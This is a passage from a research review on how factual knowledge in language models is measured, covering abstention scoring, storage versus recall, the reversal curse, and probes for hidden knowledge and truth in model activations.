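where s is the share of right answers and k is the number of options. The formula assumes that the model can't rule out any option. If it can always rule out two, k is in effect 2, the 30 wrong answers imply 60 guesses, and the model knew only 40 answers.

Lucky guesses are rarer when a question doesn't list possible answers, but how rare depends on the question. A random guess will almost never match one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented birth dates, while one guess in 20 may be right for the birth year of a footballer who is still playing. No single value of k fits a test that mixes such questions.

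### How to score "I don't know"

Haas and colleagues use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. If a hesitant answer does settle on a candidate, the grader marks that candidate right or wrong. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage right among all questions and the percentage right among attempted ones. This simplifies to

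F1 = 2 × right answers / (questions + attempts).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted 355 of the 1,000 questions and got 192 right, so its F1 is 384/1,355, or 28.3%. The table compares Opus 4 with four other models from 2025. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of those attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
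|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% | 24.6% | −5.8 |
| o4-mini | 96.5% | 23.0% | 23.8% | 23.4% | −50.5 |

Of the last three models, o4-mini gave the most correct answers but had the lowest F1, because it almost never declined to answer. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted. This doesn't show that they knew the same amount, because Claude Opus 4 may have declined to answer the questions it found hardest.

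F1 discourages guessing only weakly. Answering one more question raises the score if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 55.6% therefore gains by guessing whenever the guess is at least 28% likely to be right.

Epoch AI instead reports the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly, so declining to answer lowers a model's score, as in Li's revised test. Models differ greatly in how often they decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI therefore began telling models with every question that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to less than 1%.

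The instruction makes scores easier to compare, but it also replaces refusals with guesses. If a model that used to decline 82% of the questions now answers them and gets one in ten right, its score rises by about 8 percentage points. The score can't show whether those correct answers were lucky guesses or facts the model had stored but not given before.

According to Epoch AI's comparison page *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the best model tested has reached 94% on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74%, and a model that Anthropic released in the same month, February 2026, scores 47%. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that web search makes the test almost trivial, and all these scores are for models without it.

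Another approach is to penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 44. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its range suggests, a model could score 44 with 72% right and 28% wrong, or with 44% right and none wrong. Those two models would know very different amounts.

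### Separating storage from recall

None of these scoring rules can distinguish a fact that is missing from one that the model fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues tried to do this by testing each fact in several ways. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and write questions about them, then discarded every fact for which any question seemed ambiguous. One of the 2,150 remaining facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson founded the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten tasks:

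- Two test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia paragraph, which stops just before "Bobby Paterson". In the other, it reads the same text but answers a question in place of the final sentence.
- Two are direct questions, in different wordings, that ask for the bassist.
- Two are reverse questions that ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

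The study tested 13 models with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each model responded to each task eight times, for about 4.5 million responses in total. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable responses are right. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of the first two tasks without thinking, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions.

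The next table gives percentages of all the facts tested. The last three columns divide up the encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
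| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits the best models.

They also say that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its recall. Their Gemma results don't support this very well. The smallest Gemma model recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, the 4-billion-parameter model 24% and the largest 47%. Recall failures still grew as a share of all facts because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

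### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The researchers infer that models store rare facts almost as reliably as popular ones but have trouble recalling them.

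The gap in encoding between rare and popular facts is small partly because both figures are close to 100%. The model failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, an elevenfold difference. Its failure rates for recall were 36.7% and 15.4%, a 2.4-fold difference. Rarity clearly affects recall, but these figures don't show that it affects encoding less.

### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A. They named this failure the "reversal curse". Calderon and colleagues found a milder form of it in nearly all the models they tested. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%.

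In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

A simpler explanation is that the model uses the answer options. The options for the reverse question about Bobby Paterson include "Love and Money", so a model can start from that name and check who the band's bassist was. Wikipedia states the fact in that direction, from band to bassist. The model can therefore answer correctly without a stored link from the bassist to the band. It can also rule out another option, Friends Again, because the question names that band as the musicians' former one.

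Some of the failures on reverse questions that Calderon and colleagues attribute to recall could instead come from missing knowledge. Both encoding tasks ask for the bassist, so they test only the direct link. Lu and colleagues found that the two directions don't share capacity, so a model may well store one without the other.

### What thinking recovers

Models trained to think before answering used thinking to recall 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall improved by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, while GPT-5's improved by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

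Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make responses more varied, so a right answer turns up by chance more often. That would make it harder for a model to answer correctly every time, but these models became more consistent. Only the Gemma models, which had no such training and were just told to think step by step, became less consistent. Thinking might also let a model infer a fact from other facts, or help it recall the fact directly.

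They favour recall, because thinking recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded, and because a question such as who played bass in a band requires no chain of reasoning. The comparison is not decisive, because facts that a model failed to encode are probably more obscure, and the model may lack the related facts needed to infer them. For reverse questions, a model could use its thinking to list candidate bands and check the bassist of each, which would combine recall with inference.

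### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model passes each of these six tasks with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that seeing the original paragraph makes no difference. It would pass at least one encoding task for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and answer all four questions correctly for 0.9⁴ = 66%. About a third of the facts would then count as encoded but not known, as they did for GPT-5, even though recall was as reliable as storage.

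A model's real results on the six tasks are not independent. If it passed either all six or none for each fact, there would be no gap. GPT-5's results show how much the rule matters. It passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, so it failed on 35%. If knowing a fact required passing only the two direct questions, it would have failed on 17%. Requiring only one of those two, to match the rule for encoding, would lower the figure further.

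Calderon and colleagues also checked their results using five other pass marks, including 99%, and three ways of handling partly correct answers. They compared their grader with one based on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of responses. The main findings held each time, but none of these checks applied the same rule to encoding and knowledge.

They also compared the formal and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. This shows that neither wording was harder overall, but not that a model passed both for the same facts, which their definition of knowledge requires. For example, a model that passes one wording for facts 1 to 7 out of ten and the other for facts 4 to 10 has a 70% pass rate on each, but it passes both for only four facts.

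The effect of thinking is better evidence of recall failure, because it comes from comparing a model's results with and without thinking on the same four questions. GPT-5 knew 62% of the facts without thinking and 84% with it, using the same weights. The 84% is slightly too high because it includes facts that the model knew without thinking but got wrong with it.

The measured share of encoded facts may also be too high, because the preceding text can help a model guess. The grader's instructions include a passage that describes Nova Scotia's climate as closer to a certain type, "although" the province is almost surrounded by water. That contrast could lead a reader who knows nothing about Nova Scotia to guess "continental". The passage isn't in the benchmark, and Calderon and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject facts that were easy to guess. Researchers could measure how many guesses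 still succeed by running the encoding tasks on facts newer than a model's training data.

The facts are also easier to store than most because they come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other text. A model that has encoded 98% of these facts may still lack many of the obscure ones that Li used to estimate model size.

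## Does a model hold facts that it fails to state?

Questioning a model reveals only the facts that appear in its answers. Researchers who can read the model's activations can also train a probe on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe does this better than any score based on the model's output, they say that the model has hidden knowledge. It is difficult to show that the probe has detected knowledge rather than something correlated with it.

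### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so Gekhman and colleagues don't judge it by a single reply. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, give every answer a score, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

The result depends on whether the score is external or internal. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations.

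Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, which makes four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If the model's output probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the wrong ones, K is 2/4 = 0.5, the average for random scores. If the model is asked to rate each answer and rates the correct one above three of the wrong ones, K is 0.75. If a probe ranks the correct answer above all four, K is 1. The probe's K is then 0.25, or 33%, higher than the best external score of 0.75.

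Because a lead on one question could be luck, the definition of hidden knowledge averages K over many facts and over all wordings of each question. A model has hidden knowledge only if the average K for its internal score exceeds the average for every possible external score by a clear margin.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model being tested, so that the wrong answers would be ones it was likely to give. They added the correct answer from the database when the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another language model graded the answers.

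The three external scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's representation of the question and answer.

The table shows Gemma's scores for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

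| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
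| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But it gives every answer a probability below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would label both correct answers wrong. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on how the answers are ranked.

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so 40% above a K of 0.5 would be 0.7. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could recognise some correct answers that they were unlikely to write.

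For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. "Never generated" here means rare rather than impossible, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

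A practical test is to use the probe to choose among the sampled answers. Always taking the most probable next token answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe instead raised it to 23.7%. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, choosing with the probe was correct for 32.0% of the questions.

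Gemma had the largest lead in K, yet the probe improved its accuracy least, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest lead, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. K includes how well answers are ordered far down the list, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one comes first. A large lead in K therefore doesn't mean that a model holds many complete answers that it fails to give.

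### Did the probe have an unfair advantage?

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, but did no training for the external scores. They removed overlaps between the training and test questions, so the probe could not have learned the test answers from its labels. They also chose training questions that the model had answered correctly. Otherwise, most correct answers in the training data would have come from questions the model knew, and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe might then have learned to detect whether the model knew about a subject, which doesn't help to rank answers to the same question.

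The researchers also checked 1,080 of the grader's decisions by hand and estimate that it was over 99% accurate, but high accuracy is easy to reach when wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 60 to 1. The grader's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a better measure here, and it was at least 95% for each type of question.

Despite these precautions, the probe could have learned to prefer well-formed names. The correct training answers were the model's most probable ones, while the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce oddly worded answers. The probe can't simply have learned to prefer probable answers, because it sometimes ranked first an answer that the model almost never gave. A classifier that saw only the text of each question and answer would have shown how well such surface clues separate correct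 answers from wrong ones, but the experiment didn't include one.

The definition also can't be fully tested, since no one can try every external score. The three that the researchers tried gave very different results, and a better prompt might have closed more of the gap. They used only one wording for each question to limit computation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be encoded facts that the right prompt or context can bring out. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a trained linear probe ranked the answers better than three common ways of reading the model's output.

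Similar gaps have appeared outside factual questions. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) found that a signal from a model's internal states was a more reliable indicator of whether code was correct than the model's output probabilities. The paper leaves open whether the signal reflects an understanding of the code or superficial patterns. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained probes on small models to predict the grades that a larger model gave to pieces of reasoning. The probes did much better than the small models did when prompted for grades.

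### Knowledge lost at the last step

The main challenge comes from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), which asked language models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were invalid, each differing from a valid one by a single edit. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, where guessing would give 0.5.

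The model's output already contained most of this information. Before it answers, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO. The margin, which is the YES score minus the NO score, was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. But it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2, the model answers YES to both, although the margin ranks them correctly. Raising the margin required for a YES from 0 to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

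| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model wrote worse answers than the middle one partly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe outscored the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model and by 0.008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output.

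That conclusion doesn't extend to the experiment on facts. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap there, because K depends only on how a score ranks the answers. P(True) compares the probabilities of two replies, so it ranks answers as a margin does. In Llama and Gemma, P(True) still ranked the answers worse than the probe did. The probe's lead over P(True) on facts can therefore be compared with its lead over the margin in logic. The lead in logic almost vanished at 8 billion parameters, while the lead on facts remained at 8 and 9 billion. This may be because logic puzzles supply everything needed for the answer in the prompt, while facts have to come from the weights.

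The controls in the logic experiment show why a text-only comparison matters. A probe trained on the model's activations for the conclusion alone still reached an AUC of 0.817, because some of the edited conclusions were implausible even without the premises. When the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, this probe's AUC fell to 0.592, compared with 0.915 for a probe that had the premises. In another test, where the models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted the 4-billion-parameter model's correctness better than the probe did (0.947 versus 0.818).

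### Can another model's activations do as well?

If a probe finds information that only the model itself contains, a probe on a different model should do worse. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own.

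But the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, any two were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs that the other would succeed. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these, a probe of a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over a probe of the other model's activations on factual questions, and no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with each model retrieving facts from its own weights.

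This is some evidence for information specific to each model, but that information is about whether a model will answer correctly, not which answer is correct. A probe could detect that a model holds many facts about Volvo without detecting whether the right answer is Volvo Buses or BMW.

### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn what the labellers believe, including their mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

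The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They record the model's activations for both and subtract the average of each group, which removes most of the difference between the words "yes" and "no". They then train a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

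The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving both statements a probability of 0.5. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.9 it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Reversing the outputs for every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can sort answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true.

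Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that many properties besides truth reverse when a statement is negated. For example, if most people believe a statement, most people disbelieve its negation. A probe for popular opinion could therefore have as low a loss as a probe for truth, and the two would differ only on common misconceptions.

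Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues generalized the objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it begins with a vowel, defines a probe that outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then exactly zero, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

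The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested what training finds in practice. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied the method to statements about whether each review was positive. The probes tended to sort the reviews by the added word. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often predicted her opinion. Consistency therefore narrows down what a probe might have found, but it doesn't show that the probe found what the model knows.

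### Do truth probes work on new topics?

A supervised probe may still detect some arbitrary property instead of truth unless its labels rule that property out. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on simple statements did badly on negated versions of similar statements, which suggests that the probes had not learned to detect truth.

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, explains why a probe trained on statements without "not" can fail on negated ones. They found two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the other reverses for negated statements. Suppose the activations along these directions are (1, 1) for a true statement without "not" and (−1, −1) for a false one, but (1, −1) for a true negated statement and (−1, 1) for a false one. A probe that adds the two activations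 perfectly separates true from false statements without "not", but it can't separate negated ones because their sum is always 0. A probe trained on both kinds of statement learns to use only the first activation. Probes trained this way also worked on topics left out of the training data.

However, short statements that researchers write are an easy case. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in models' own answers, but the probes transferred poorly between datasets unless the tasks required similar skills. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), another group's probe could predict from the question whether a model would answer trivia correctly, but mathematical reasoning proved harder.

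One reason may be that a model can produce some false answers in the same way as true ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a false answer came from a strong learned association, the model's internal processing was almost the same as for a correct answer. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. "BMW" as the maker of the B58 could be such an answer, since BMW does make a B58. However, Gemma's probe ranked it below both correct answers, so the two kinds can sometimes be told apart.

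### What a model can put into words

A model may have no way to report some of the information in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a representation that a model can put into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, their method finds the direction in a layer's activations that most raises the chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the direction reflects what the model could say in general. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

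Researchers tested the J-space by first recording Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of items, such as sports, from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each item's name. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which held the rest. They then asked the model to think of an item and name it. Swapping one item's J-space part for another's put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder with equal strength did so in 5%.

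The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions for their effect on the output. A more informative finding is that the model uses some information without the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. A probe could therefore find the passage's language outside the J-space, and the model would be using that information, but it could still report the wrong language.

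Whether information enters the J-space can also depend on the prompt. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and determined its answer. A model may therefore easily report information under one prompt that seems unavailable under another. Calderon and colleagues suggest something similar about stored facts.

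These experiments mostly concern information that a prompt supplies or evokes, whereas hidden knowledge concerns answers stored in the weights. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. Absence from the J-space may therefore not explain why Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses". Researchers could test this on questions where a probe ranks first an answer that the model never generated. They would add that answer's J-space directions to the activations and check whether the model then gives it more often than it gives wrong answers strengthened by the same amount.
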